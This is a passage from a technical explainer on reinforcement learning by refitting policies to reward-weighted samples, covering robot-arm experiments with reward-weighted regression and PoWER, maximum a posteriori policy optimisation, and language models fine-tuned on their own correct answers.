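The convergence proofs assume that a policy can match its reweighted target and that the learner knows the exact averages. Neither assumption holds for a robot arm. Its motor commands are continuous, so its policy has to be a formula with a limited number of parameters. Every trial takes time and strains the machine, so the learner has to estimate the averages from a limited number of trials.

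### Fitting a continuous action

A common policy for continuous actions is a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state. The mean is θᵀφ(s), where φ(s) is a fixed list of numbers describing the state and θ holds an adjustable coefficient for each. The variance σ² sets how widely the policy explores. For a single action a,

log π(a|s) = −log σ − (a − θᵀφ(s))² / (2σ²) + constant.

Let qᵢ be the weight of sample i divided by the sum of all the weights. The refit maximizes Σ qᵢ · log π(aᵢ|sᵢ). Only the squared error contains θ, so the best θ minimizes

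Σ qᵢ · (aᵢ − θᵀφ(sᵢ))².

This is weighted least squares, a standard way to fit a line to points when some count more than others. Peters and Schaal write the solution as θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀWY, where Φ has one row of state features per sample, Y lists the actions and W holds the weights. The best σ² is then the weighted average squared distance between the actions and the mean given by the new θ.

Suppose the commuter leaves 0, 10 and 20 minutes before eight on three mornings and earns rewards of 1, 1 and 2. The refitted policy leaves 12.5 minutes before eight on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 minutes.

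Peters and Schaal's rule for adapting the temperature 1/τ comes from the same kind of fit. The rule sets 1/τ to the weighted average cost, which maximizes Σ qᵢ · log[τ · exp(−τ · costᵢ)]. Without the factor τ in front of the exponential, the best value would be τ = 0, which gives every sample the same weight. As the costs fall, τ rises, so the weights still separate good commands from slightly better ones.

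Peters and Schaal applied the method to robot arms with more joints than the task needs. Many combinations of motor commands then give the hand the same acceleration, and the learner should find the one with the highest reward. Least squares averages commands, and the average of two commands that work may not work. But while the joints' positions and velocities stay nearly constant, the hand's acceleration depends linearly on the command, so averaging is safe. They therefore divided the states into small regions and fitted a separate linear policy in each.

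Peters and Schaal tested this on two simulated arms, which first made random movements to collect data, then kept learning as they worked. After about two hours of training, an arm with three joints traced a figure of eight accurately, using commands almost identical to the calculated optimum. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed the path almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. They suggest that this arm needed more training and more careful tuning of the regions.

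Peters and Kober later ran the method on a real seven-joint arm. The exploration noise was too small to see with the naked eye, yet the arm learned to follow a figure of eight while tracing it, and became nearly as accurate as a controller calculated from a model of the arm. In these tasks the reward for each command arrives immediately, which makes it easy to tell which commands were good.

### Exploring with whole movements

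*Policy search for motor primitives in robotics* (Kober and Peters, 2010) studies movements that are rewarded only as a whole. Adding fresh noise to every command works badly for such movements. An arm's inertia smooths out rapid changes, so the perturbations largely cancel, but the jerks still strain the motors. The noise in the learning signal also grows with the number of time steps.

Their method, Policy Learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns (PoWER), adds the noise to the policy's parameters instead. Each trial is then a smooth variation on the whole movement. In the simplest case, with one perturbation ε per trial and a reward R at the end, the update for each parameter is

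new θ = old θ + E[ε · R] / E[R].

If three trials changed a parameter by +1, −1 and +2 and earned 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the update adds 0.8 to it.

PoWER also reuses old trials, with importance weights to correct for the change of policy. Many poor trials can together outweigh a few good ones, so Kober and Peters keep only the best trials, roughly as many as there are parameters.

Kober and Peters compared five methods on two simulated reaching tasks with ten parameters, averaging over 20 learning runs. PoWER learned fastest and found slightly better movements than the rest. Reward-weighted regression, extended to whole movements but still adding noise to every command, came last in both tasks. Kober and Peters conclude that the method does not generalize well from immediate rewards. The comparison doesn't show which of PoWER's changes mattered most, because only PoWER reused old trials. In a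 later test, where a real arm had to swing up a heavy pendulum, reward-weighted regression did better than in simulation, but PoWER was still ahead.

The hardest task was ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings up a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. A person first guided the robot's arm through the movement. When the robot repeated it, the ball missed the cup by several centimetres. PoWER then adjusted 217 parameters, 31 for each of the seven joints. The reward depended on how far the ball was from the centre of the cup as it fell past the rim. The robot made its first catch after 42 to 45 trials, caught the ball regularly after about 75, and caught it every time after 100. Kober and Peters estimated that nine-year-olds need about 35 attempts for a first catch.

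A hundred trials are far too few to explore 217 parameters thoroughly, but the demonstration had already brought the ball above the rim, so every trial earned some reward and the search could stay close to a movement that nearly worked. Tripling the number of parameters hardly changed the number of trials needed.

### Stuck on the lower peak

A restricted policy can settle on a local optimum, as the learner with one probability for two choices did. A normally distributed policy can do the same because it has only one peak. Suppose the commuter's reward has a peak of 1 for leaving at 8:00 and a peak of 2 for leaving at 7:00, when the roads are emptier. Each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The table shows exact refits from two starting policies, both centred on 8:00.

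| Refits so far | Average reward, starting spread 10 minutes | Average reward, starting spread 50 minutes | Average departure, starting spread 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 8:00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 7:31 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 7:22 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 7:14 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 7:08 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 7:03 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 7:00 |

The narrow policy almost never leaves near 7:00, so its refits settle on 8:00. A policy that could take any shape would converge on 7:00 even from the same narrow start, because each refit would double the probability of leaving at 7:00 relative to 8:00. After 26 refits, 7:00 would become the more likely time.

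Wider exploration at the start solves this problem but yields less reward for the first three refits. On a real robot, large random movements can also be dangerous. Kober and Peters relied on a good starting policy instead. When the robot had to hit a target with a ball hanging from the ceiling, learning was reliable if the first attempt missed by no more than about 50 centimetres.

They also changed the rewards to remove local optima. In ball-in-a-cup, hitting the bottom of the cup from below brings the ball very close to the target, so the reward counts the ball only on its way down. In another task, the arm had to drop a ball on a string into a small cup. Rewarding a single distance often taught the arm to hit the cup's side, so they used the sum of the ball's distances from the top, centre and bottom of the cup. Such fixes require someone to foresee the wrong solution or notice it during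 testing.

### When the spread shrinks too soon

A policy can also stop short of the optimum when there is no local optimum to trap it. Suppose leaving earlier is always better, the policy's standard deviation is 10 minutes, and each refit keeps the better half of a very large number of mornings. The first refit moves the average departure 8 minutes earlier. But departure times vary less among the mornings it keeps than in the full set, so the standard deviation falls to 6 minutes. The next two refits move the average by 4.8 and 2.9 minutes, and however many follow, the average never moves more than about 20 minutes from where it began. Keeping the best tenth instead raises that limit to only 30 minutes.

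PoWER measures the variance around the old mean, so a shift in the mean adds to the variance. In this example, the standard deviation stays at 10 minutes and the average moves 8 minutes with every refit. Near a peak, where good actions lie on both sides of the mean, the spread still shrinks. The larger variance is not the best fit to the weighted samples, but it fits them at least as well as the old policy does, so Dayan and Hinton's bound still holds with exact averages. However, this method can cause too much exploration. If each refit keeps only the best tenth of the samples, the standard deviation on the slope grows by 80% per round.

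Refitting to small batches shrinks the policy's variance even when every action is equally good. The variance of ten samples around their own mean is, on average, 10% lower than the variance of the policy that produced them. If each round refits the policy to ten samples, about 35% of the original variance remains on average after ten rounds, and about 0.5% after 50.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) describes a related collapse in control policies that kept imitating their own new data after the original training data was discarded. Their actions became much less varied, and they explored less of their surroundings. The scores from the model that judged their actions then stopped separating good states from bad ones. Switching off the imitation prevented the initial loss of variety. The paper traces the collapse to degenerating representations inside the network, so a shrinking normal distribution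 explains at most part of it.

Losing all variety can be correct, since the policy with the highest expected reward may always take the same action. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) shows in theory that repeated reward-weighted training alone makes an image generator converge to the single output with the highest reward. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty on the distance from a reference model, which keeps the images varied but lowers their reward somewhat.

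Another remedy is an entropy term, a bonus for keeping the policy spread out. It too lowers the reward if it stays in place after the learner has found the peak. For the commuter, keeping a standard deviation of 5 minutes around the 7:00 peak would lose 11% of the maximum reward. Reducing the bonus over time avoids most of this loss, but someone has to decide how quickly to reduce it.

### Good actions lost by chance

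When the list of actions is finite, a policy can lose some of them in a single round. An action with probability 0.01 is missing from a batch of 50 samples about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). If the policy stores one probability per action, the refit then sets the missing action's probability to zero, and no later batch can contain it.

Even if the rare action appears in the first batch, it can still be lost by being absent from a later one. Suppose its reward is 2 and the alternative's is 1. With batches of 50, the learner eventually loses the better action in about 67% of runs, or about 91% if the better action's reward is only 1.1. Geneticists call the same effect drift, in which a useful mutation usually disappears while it is still rare.

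Brun and Sun leave open how many runs repeated success conditioning needs. An action with probability 0.01 needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and an action with probability 0.001 needs 2,995.

Limiting how far the policy moves in each round requires less data per round. If the learner moves only a tenth of the way from the old policy to the refitted one, the probability of an action missing from the batch falls from 1% to 0.9% instead of to zero. Smaller steps also average out random variation between batches, but progress per round is roughly a tenth as fast.

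Exploration can bring back an action that has disappeared from the policy. Russo suggests adding exploration while collecting data, so that the policy producing the runs differs from the one being trained. If the commuter chose between the highway and the side streets by coin toss on one morning in ten, each road would have a probability of at least 5%, and a batch of 50 mornings would miss a given road at most 8% of the time. Once the commuter had learned the best route, these coin tosses would lower the success rate from 60% to 58%. With thousands of possible actions, though, random choices would seldom include the right one.

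### How completely to fit each batch

A neural network policy usually gives each action a score and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. No probability can then reach exactly zero after a finite number of training steps, but it can become so small that the policy almost never samples the action.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed incomplete refits for a single decision with such scores. Their method takes S training steps on samples from one policy before collecting new ones. With S = 1 it is REINFORCE, and with a very large S it is almost a complete refit. They proved that the method converges to the best action for any fixed S if the step size is small enough. The remaining gap eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the total number of training steps, whatever S is.

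The choice of S matters much more when the best action starts with a small probability x. With K actions, REINFORCE needs at least on the order of 1/xᴷ⁻¹ steps, while a suitable S of about 1/x reduces this to about (1/x) · log(1/x). For three actions and x = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from a million to 7,000.

REINFORCE changes an action's score in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage, so the score of a common action that is slightly above average can rise more than that of a rare action that is far better. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89 and starting probabilities of 0.05%, 10% and 89.95%. The first REINFORCE step raises the second-best action's score 16 times as much as the best action's. A complete refit instead multiplies each action's probability by its reward divided by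 the average reward, so the best action's probability always grows by the largest factor.

These results assume infinitely many samples. If the best action is rare and missing from a batch, fitting the policy completely to that batch pushes the action's probability towards zero. A few training steps barely change it, because the push is proportional to the action's current probability, which is already small. Fitting each batch more fully therefore helps preserve a rare action only if the batch contains it. Wang and colleagues leave the question of how many samples are needed to future work.

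Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) account for finite samples in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study language models that start with a reasonable chance of giving a best answer, measured by C, the average number of tries needed to produce one. They construct a problem in which C starts at 6 or less, yet REINFORCE makes the best answer exponentially rare while the expected reward rises at every step. This happens even with exact averages instead of samples, and a penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent it.

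The remedy they analyse penalizes distance from the most recent policy instead. The target for each round is then a modest reweighting of that policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward. If every round comes close enough to its target, then for most questions the chance of a best answer stays at least half its original value throughout training.

Each policy must match its target very closely. With C = 6 and a moderate penalty, ten rounds guarantee an expected reward within 0.25 of the best, where rewards run up to 1, but only if each policy's KL divergence from its target is at most about 8 millionths. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO can meet this requirement for policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. Their bound on the number of samples is proportional to C/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted gap to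 the best reward, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about eight. The proof also assumes that the reward is linear in the same features, which need not be true for a real language model.

### Lucky trials that stay in the record

Discarding all but the best trials, as PoWER does, can select for luck if rewards are noisy. In the earlier example, the sure thing pays 1 and the gamble pays 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Consider a learner that tries them equally often and keeps its ten best trials. After 20 trials, it typically keeps about seven sure things and three winning gambles, so the refitted policy correctly favours the sure thing. After 60 trials, it typically keeps ten winning gambles and nothing else, so the refitted policy always gambles.

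Collecting more trials therefore makes the choice worse if the number kept stays the same. Reusing old trials can do the same, because a lucky result stays in the record and new trials are ranked against it. Keeping a fixed share of the trials prevents the cutoff from rising just because the record grows, but as the previous section explained, too small a share still favours volatile actions.

The learner can also repeat each choice and rank it by its average reward. With four repetitions, the gamble's average exceeds the sure thing's reward 11% of the time, down from 33%, but the learner needs four times as many trials. Repetition was less necessary for ball-in-a-cup, since a robot can reproduce a movement precisely, and a movement that had succeeded only by luck would not have gone on to catch the ball every time.

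## Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

Averaging several results for each action before comparing actions helps a learner avoid mistaking a lucky result for a good action, but repeating every choice takes many trials. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) gets its averages from a learned estimate of Q instead. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues developed it at DeepMind to control simulated bodies, and described it in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018).

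Weighting actions by the exponential of their sampled returns favours risky actions. MPO also uses exponential weights, but it averages returns over chance events before taking the exponential, so it still aims to maximise expected return.

### Keeping the true dynamics

The derivation begins, like Levine's tutorial, by treating a trajectory as a success with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)/η), where η is the temperature. If p is the distribution of the policy's own trajectories and q is any other distribution over trajectories, Jensen's inequality gives

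η · log E[exp(R/η)] ≥ E_q[R] − η · KL(q‖p).

The average on the left is over p. The right side is the bound that MPO tries to raise.

If q can be any distribution, the best choice is the posterior, which is proportional to p(τ) · exp(R(τ)/η) and makes the two sides equal. This posterior changes the transition probabilities as well as the action probabilities. The left side is a risk-seeking objective.

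MPO therefore allows only those distributions that keep the true dynamics and starting state:

q(τ) = p(s₁) · q(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · q(a₂|s₂) · …

The dynamics factors in q and p are now identical, so they cancel in the KL divergence. What remains compares only action probabilities, and the bound becomes

E_q[ Σ ( rₜ − η · KL(q(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

With discounting, each term in the sum also has a factor γᵗ. The sum is the expected return of a policy q that a learner could really follow, minus a penalty for differing from π. *FLAG* (2026) uses the same restriction to train flow policies, which turn random noise into actions.

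The sure thing (always a reward of 1) and the gamble (a reward of 2 a third of the time, otherwise 0) show the difference. In the table, the policy starts out equally likely to choose either, and the temperature η is 0.91, so exp(R/η) equals 3^R.

| | Old policy | Unrestricted posterior | Restricted to true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sure thing | 50% | 45% | 59% |
| Chance that a gamble wins | 33% | 82% | 33% |
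| Value of the bound | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Average pay when a learner copies the choices | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The unrestricted posterior reaches the higher bound by assigning a high probability to risky actions succeeding. A learner that copies its choices gets less reward than before. The restricted distribution can improve the bound only through better choices of action.

### Why the expected return cannot fall

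Suppose the E-step finds the q that maximises the bound among all distributions that keep the true dynamics. If q were equal to π, the penalty would be zero and the bound would equal J(π), the old policy's expected return, so the best q gives a bound of at least J(π). The penalty is never negative, so the expected return of q is at least as high as the bound.

If the M-step sets the new policy equal to q, then

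J(new policy) ≥ bound ≥ J(old policy).

In the example, these three numbers are 0.86, 0.85 and 0.83. The next round's penalty is relative to the new policy, so it starts again at zero. It limits each step without changing the final objective, whereas a penalty towards a fixed model would change that objective.

Finding the best q over whole runs is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with a penalty subtracted from each reward. MPO avoids this with a partial E-step. It uses the Q of the old policy and, in each state, maximizes

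Σ q(a|s) · Q(s,a) − η · KL(q(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

The solution is

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η).

The partial step assumes that after one new decision the learner goes back to following the old policy. For the commuter with two decisions, this makes the train look worse than driving, because the old policy often waits for the bus. At a temperature of 0.2, the partial step cuts the train's share from 50% to 33%. A full E-step would account for the better choices at the station and raise the train's share to 52%. The partial step still improves the overall success rate from 43% to 53%, and the full step improves it to 55%.

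If Q is exact and the policy is set equal to q, the partial step also never lowers any state's value, by the same argument as for reward-weighted refits.

A neural network usually cannot match q in every state, which weakens the guarantee. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that small enough gradient steps do not lower the bound, assuming an exact Q and no prior preference among network parameters. But the policy's expected return can lie below the bound, so the return could fall in a round where the bound rises.

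### Learning Q from stored runs

MPO stores past states, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and uses them to train a neural network to predict Q. Minimizing the squared error makes the network predict an average, so its best prediction for the gamble is the average reward of 2/3.

The stored runs came from older policies, which may have chosen later actions differently from the current policy. MPO corrects for this with a method called Retrace, which starts with the network's current prediction and adjusts it using the rewards that followed. At each later action in the run, Retrace multiplies the remaining adjustments by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the learner took it, capped at 1. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take a stored action, the adjustments from that action onward count half as much.

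The next step needs no new trials. For each stored state, MPO draws several actions from the current policy, scores them with the Q network, and weights each by exp(Q/η). On a robot, MPO can therefore compare many possible movements in a situation where the robot tried only one.

With exact average returns for the sure thing and the gamble, the policy chose the sure thing with a probability of about 97% after ten rounds at a temperature of 0.91, and its average return was 0.99. Exponentiating sampled returns instead, at the same temperature, left the probability of choosing the sure thing at only 12%.

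### Choosing the temperature

Adding a constant to every reward does not change MPO's target, because it multiplies every action's weight by the same factor. Rewards of 11 and 10⅔ therefore give the same update as 1 and 2/3, whereas adding 10 to the rewards slowed reward-weighted regression from 12 refits to 150. MPO also allows negative rewards.

Multiplying the rewards does matter. If every reward is 100 times as large, the temperature must be too, or the target will put nearly all its probability on one action. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore fix the size of the step instead of the temperature. They limit the average KL divergence of the target from the current policy to ε, and find the matching temperature by minimizing the dual function

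g(η) = η · ε + η · E_s[ log Σ π(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η) ],

where E_s is an average over stored states. The slope of g at any temperature is ε minus the average KL divergence that this temperature produces. If the target would move too far, the slope is negative and the minimum lies at a higher temperature. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the target moves by exactly the permitted amount.

The experiments used ε = 0.1. If the policy starts with even odds on the sure thing and the gamble, this gives a temperature of 0.35 and a target of 72% on the sure thing. With payments 100 times as large, the temperature becomes 35 and the target stays the same.

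All states share one temperature, so the policy changes most in the states where the choice of action makes the most difference.

### The fit and the meaning of "a posteriori"

The M-step fits the policy network to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, but also uses a prior, a probability distribution over the network's parameters before the fit. Choosing the most probable parameters given both the prior and the likelihood is called maximum a posteriori estimation, which gives MPO its name. The posterior in the name is over the policy's parameters, not over trajectories.

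The prior is a normal distribution centred on the current parameters. To a good approximation, it acts as a penalty on KL(old policy ‖ new policy). Abdolmaleki and colleagues again replace the penalty with a hard limit. Because the prior moves with the policy after every round, it acts more like a restraint on step size than a lasting belief about good policies.

This second limit is useful because a target built from a few sampled actions gives no direct information about the actions in between. A network could fit the samples closely and still change its behaviour elsewhere.

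For normally distributed policies, MPO sets separate limits of 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance, which measures the spread. With one action dimension, the mean can move by up to 0.45 standard deviations per round, while the standard deviation can change by only about 1%. The tight covariance limit slows the early loss of variety that can stop a refitted policy short of the optimum.

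*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the target has two peaks, a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood may spread across both and often produce actions between them that work badly, because maximum likelihood favors covering all of the target's probability. Minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction would usually concentrate the policy on one peak.

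### Experiments with simulated bodies

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems such as balancing a pole, swimming and walking. They used the same KL limits throughout. They compared MPO with their own implementations of PPO, which discards its data after each round, and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which reuses stored data and updates its policy by following the slope of a learned Q.

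MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average, or about a million time steps, to reach its best performance. In several tasks PPO took about ten times as long. DDPG learned the simpler tasks quickly but was slower when rewards were rare or the body had many joints.

The largest difference was on a task where a two-dimensional walker had to cross an obstacle course. PPO needed about a million trajectories to find a good policy, while MPO found one at least as good in about 70,000. MPO also learned to steer a humanoid with 22 degrees of freedom through an obstacle course.

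Removing parts of the method on three of the tasks helped show which parts mattered. Limiting the target to a normal distribution slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. Replacing the automatic KL limit with an entropy bonus worked well only when the bonus was tuned for each task. When the entropy-bonus version also scored one action per state instead of several, it performed worst of the versions that reused stored data.

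On five Atari games, with the same KL limits, MPO matched the best listed score in Pong and came close in Tennis. In Breakout and Q*bert it scored less than half the best listed result.

These experiments show that MPO learns quickly from stored data, but they provide little evidence about how it handles luck, because the simulated physics is almost deterministic.

### Three methods and what they limit

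MPO is close to relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altün introduced in 2010. REPS also builds an exponential target within a KL limit and then fits a policy to it. But its target is a joint distribution over states and actions, so the limit also covers changes in how often the learner visits each state. MPO uses the states as sampled from the buffer and changes only the action probabilities. This lets it score several actions in the same state without trying them.

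Later in 2018, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues) changed how the fit treats the mean and spread of a normal distribution.

| Method | What the target can change | Limit on the target | Limit on the fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPS | States and actions jointly | KL from the observed joint distribution | None |
| MPO | Actions in each stored state | Average KL from the current policy | KL limits on mean and covariance, fitted together |
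| Follow-up method | Actions in each stored state | Average KL, or fixed weights by rank | KL limits on mean and covariance, fitted separately |

The follow-up fits the mean with the old covariance held fixed, and the covariance with the old mean held fixed. The spread can then grow when the best actions lie far from the old mean, as it does in PoWER. In a test with a known Q function, MPO's joint fit kept shrinking the spread and stopped short of the optimum, while the separate fits first widened the spread, then narrowed it around the best action.

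The experimenters tested this version on 31 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, the settings that a user must choose. It performed about as well as DDPG and a related method on simple bodies, and better on complex ones, including a humanoid with 56 action dimensions that had to learn to stand. It was the only method to solve all three obstacle courses, and it did so on one workstation, where earlier work had needed 32 to 128 parallel data collectors.

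The same settings worked on one humanoid task with returns of about 4 million, far larger than in the other tasks, whereas a fixed temperature would have needed retuning.

*Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) groups MPO and REPS with advantage-weighted regression because all three alternate between building a target and fitting a policy to it. But advantage-weighted regression exponentiates sampled returns, so unlike MPO, it has no protection against returns that are high by luck.

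### Overestimating Q

Replacing sampled returns with a learned Q removes the optimism caused by lucky returns, but it adds a new source of optimism because the exponential weights favour actions whose values the Q network overestimates.

Suppose many actions in a state are equally good, and the network's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The target then gives more weight to the overestimated actions, so its predicted value exceeds its true value by σ²/η. Lowering the temperature η enlarges this error, just as it strengthens the preference for lucky returns.

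MPO's first protection against overestimation is its limit on how far the target can move from the current policy. At ε = 0.1, the predicted value in this example exceeds the true value by at most about 0.45σ, whereas a greedy learner that chose the action with the highest estimated value out of 20 would overestimate by about 1.9σ.

New data provide the second protection, because if the policy takes an overestimated action more often, the buffer fills with that action's real results and the estimate falls. In about 4% of cases, the average payment still exceeds 1 after 20 gambles. After 100, this happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

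The correction works less well for actions whose value the network underestimates. The policy takes them less often, so the buffer receives little data that would correct the estimate. In longer tasks, errors can also spread between states, because the network learns a state's value partly from its own predictions for later states.

The follow-up contains some evidence that the limits matter because of these errors. In the tests with a known Q function, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the limit on the mean to 5, which hardly restricts it. When a humanoid learned to stand using a learned Q function, the strictest of the three limits they tried, 0.001, worked best. With no limits on the fit, learning became unstable and final performance was much lower. On one obstacle course, however, too strict a limit slowed learning.

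Shah and colleagues found similar problems in more than 33,000 runs on a task based on a water treatment plant, where the learner sets a pump's controls. MPO was among the methods they studied, but their clearest tests of the learned value estimates used a simpler method. Larger value networks made that method's results vary less from run to run, as did mixing the observed reward into the estimate.

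Using the second remedy in MPO would bring back some of the preference for actions that got high rewards by luck, because it would put an observed reward inside MPO's exponential weight.

### Convergence with exact and estimated values

If Q is exact and the temperature is fixed, MPO's update is the same as that of natural policy gradient for policies that store a separate score for every action in every state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that this method approaches the optimal value at a rate that does not depend on the number of states. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) showed that the gap to that value shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, whatever the temperature. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies the same update without discounting.

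Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, show that a broad family of updates, including this one, converges to a single optimal policy at any fixed temperature when there are finitely many states and actions. This is stronger than convergence in value, which would still allow the policy to keep shifting between equally good actions. The gap in value is eventually multiplied by about exp(−Δ/η) each round, where Δ is the smallest difference in value between a best action and the next best. For the sure thing and the gamble, Δ is 1/3 and each round removes about 31% of the gap.

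MPO's update can also recover faster from a bad start than a reward-weighted refit. In the commuter example where walking from the station starts with a probability of one in a million, reward-weighted refits take 76 rounds to make the train more likely than driving, while MPO's update takes 20 at a temperature of 0.2. The train's probability still falls to about one in 1,400 first, so a learner with few recorded trips could stop taking the train altogether.

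These theorems do not cover MPO as people run it, with a learned Q and a hard KL limit. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) shows why the hard limit matters. With a penalty at a fixed temperature, a small difference between the estimated values of two actions produces a small step, and errors in successive rounds tend to cancel. With a hard limit, the learner takes the largest permitted step towards whichever action looks better, even if the difference is tiny and due to noise.

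Their example has two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 1 and 20 samples per round. The worse action looks better in at least 13% of rounds, so a learner with a hard limit repeatedly moves away from the best policy, while the penalized version converges.

Lazić and colleagues prove this for TRPO, which measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction from MPO's E-step. The direction affects how much damage one error can do. With a limit of 0.1, a wrong estimate can raise the probability of the worse action from 0.1% to about 10% under TRPO, but only to about 4% in MPO's target. MPO still has the same basic problem, because in a state with two actions its target also moves as far as the limit allows, however small the estimated difference between them. Reducing ε over time would help, but it would also slow learning.

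Better estimates of Q help too. *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) analyses a related method that improves the policy and the value estimates together. Its bound on progress per round includes the error in the value estimates multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at MPO's discount factor of 0.99. The bound may be loose, but it shows how small errors can matter in long tasks.

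### A version without a learned Q

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) adapts the scheme to language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring rule grades them. The method rescales the scores to have the same spread for every prompt, then forms the target by multiplying each answer's old probability by an exponential of its rescaled score. The rescaling replaces the dual function, and no network has to learn Q.

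In one test, a small model had to reproduce ten symbols in reverse order and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. After training on the same number of prompts, the model made a mistake in 7.4% of sequences, compared with 50.4% when trained with GRPO. When Kaddour left the old probabilities out of the target, the error rate stayed above 99%.

An exact check gives a finished answer the same score every time, so a single observed score equals the average. If the scoring were noisy, exponentiating a single score would again favour answers that scored well by luck.

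## Language models trained on their own correct answers

If a check always gives the same answer the same score, a learner can imitate the correct answers without a learned Q or exponential weights. A language model writes several solutions to each question in a training set. A program discards solutions whose final answers don't match the known ones, or whose code fails test cases. Further training on the remaining solutions, called fine-tuning, makes them more probable, and the new model writes the next batch. This is success conditioning, with the question as the starting state and each token as an action.

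Russo describes the method as a core part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text. Meta used it for its Llama models, and DeepSeek used it to stabilize the reinforcement learning of its R1 model.

### From STaR to ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues published an early version, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. Their model wrote one solution per question, always choosing the most probable next token. If the solution was wrong, they showed the model the correct answer and had it write a solution that led to that answer. In 2023, Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples several solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. That year, Gulcehre and colleagues also introduced ReST (reinforced self-training), which draws one large set of samples and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score a sample needs to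 be included each time.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST into a method called ReST-EM, which they derived from expectation-maximization in the same way as Dayan and Hinton. The observed event is a correct answer, and the hidden variable is the solution the model wrote. The E-step's target is therefore the model's own distribution over solutions with the wrong ones removed, which can be sampled by generating solutions and discarding the wrong ones. The M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on those samples.

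In every round, ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model instead of the latest one. The choice of starting model would make no difference if the fit were exact. But a partial fit that starts from the original model first has to match the policy that generated the samples, and until it does, Dayan and Hinton's bound does not guarantee an improvement. Singh and colleagues found that both starting models led to similar accuracy on the programming tasks used for training, but restarting from the original model gave much better results on a different programming test.

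### Three rounds of mathematics and programming

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming task. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions to each so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

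On new mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a small model and 6.3 for the largest. On new programming tasks, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model reached 41% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while on APPS a second round lowered accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems, however, kept rising steadily. This pattern suggests overfitting, in which a model learns the solutions to particular problems more than skills it can use elsewhere. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, which may be why overfitting was worse there.

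The models learned more from their own solutions than from human-written ones. Part of this advantage came from quantity, since the datasets usually had only one human solution per problem. To control for quantity, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved and fine-tuned on exactly one solution to each, written either by a person or by the model. The model's solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because they resemble what the model already writes. But resemblance cannot be the only factor, because a small PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from its own. The researchers attribute this to the larger model having solved more of the questions.

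### Why one exact round would be enough

These gains are far smaller than the theory of exact refits would suggest. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and adding a token always has the same result. If s′ is the text after adding token a to s, then Q(s,a) = V(s′), so the refit multiplies the token's probability by V(s′)/V(s). Over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel:

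[V(s₂)/V(s₁)] · [V(s₃)/V(s₂)] · … = V(finished text) / V(s₁)

With a fixed checker, V(finished text) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and V(s₁) is the model's original success rate on the question. If that rate is 20%, one exact refit makes every correct solution five times as probable and removes all the wrong ones, so the model always answers correctly. A second refit changes nothing, because V and Q now equal 1 for every state and action the model still reaches.

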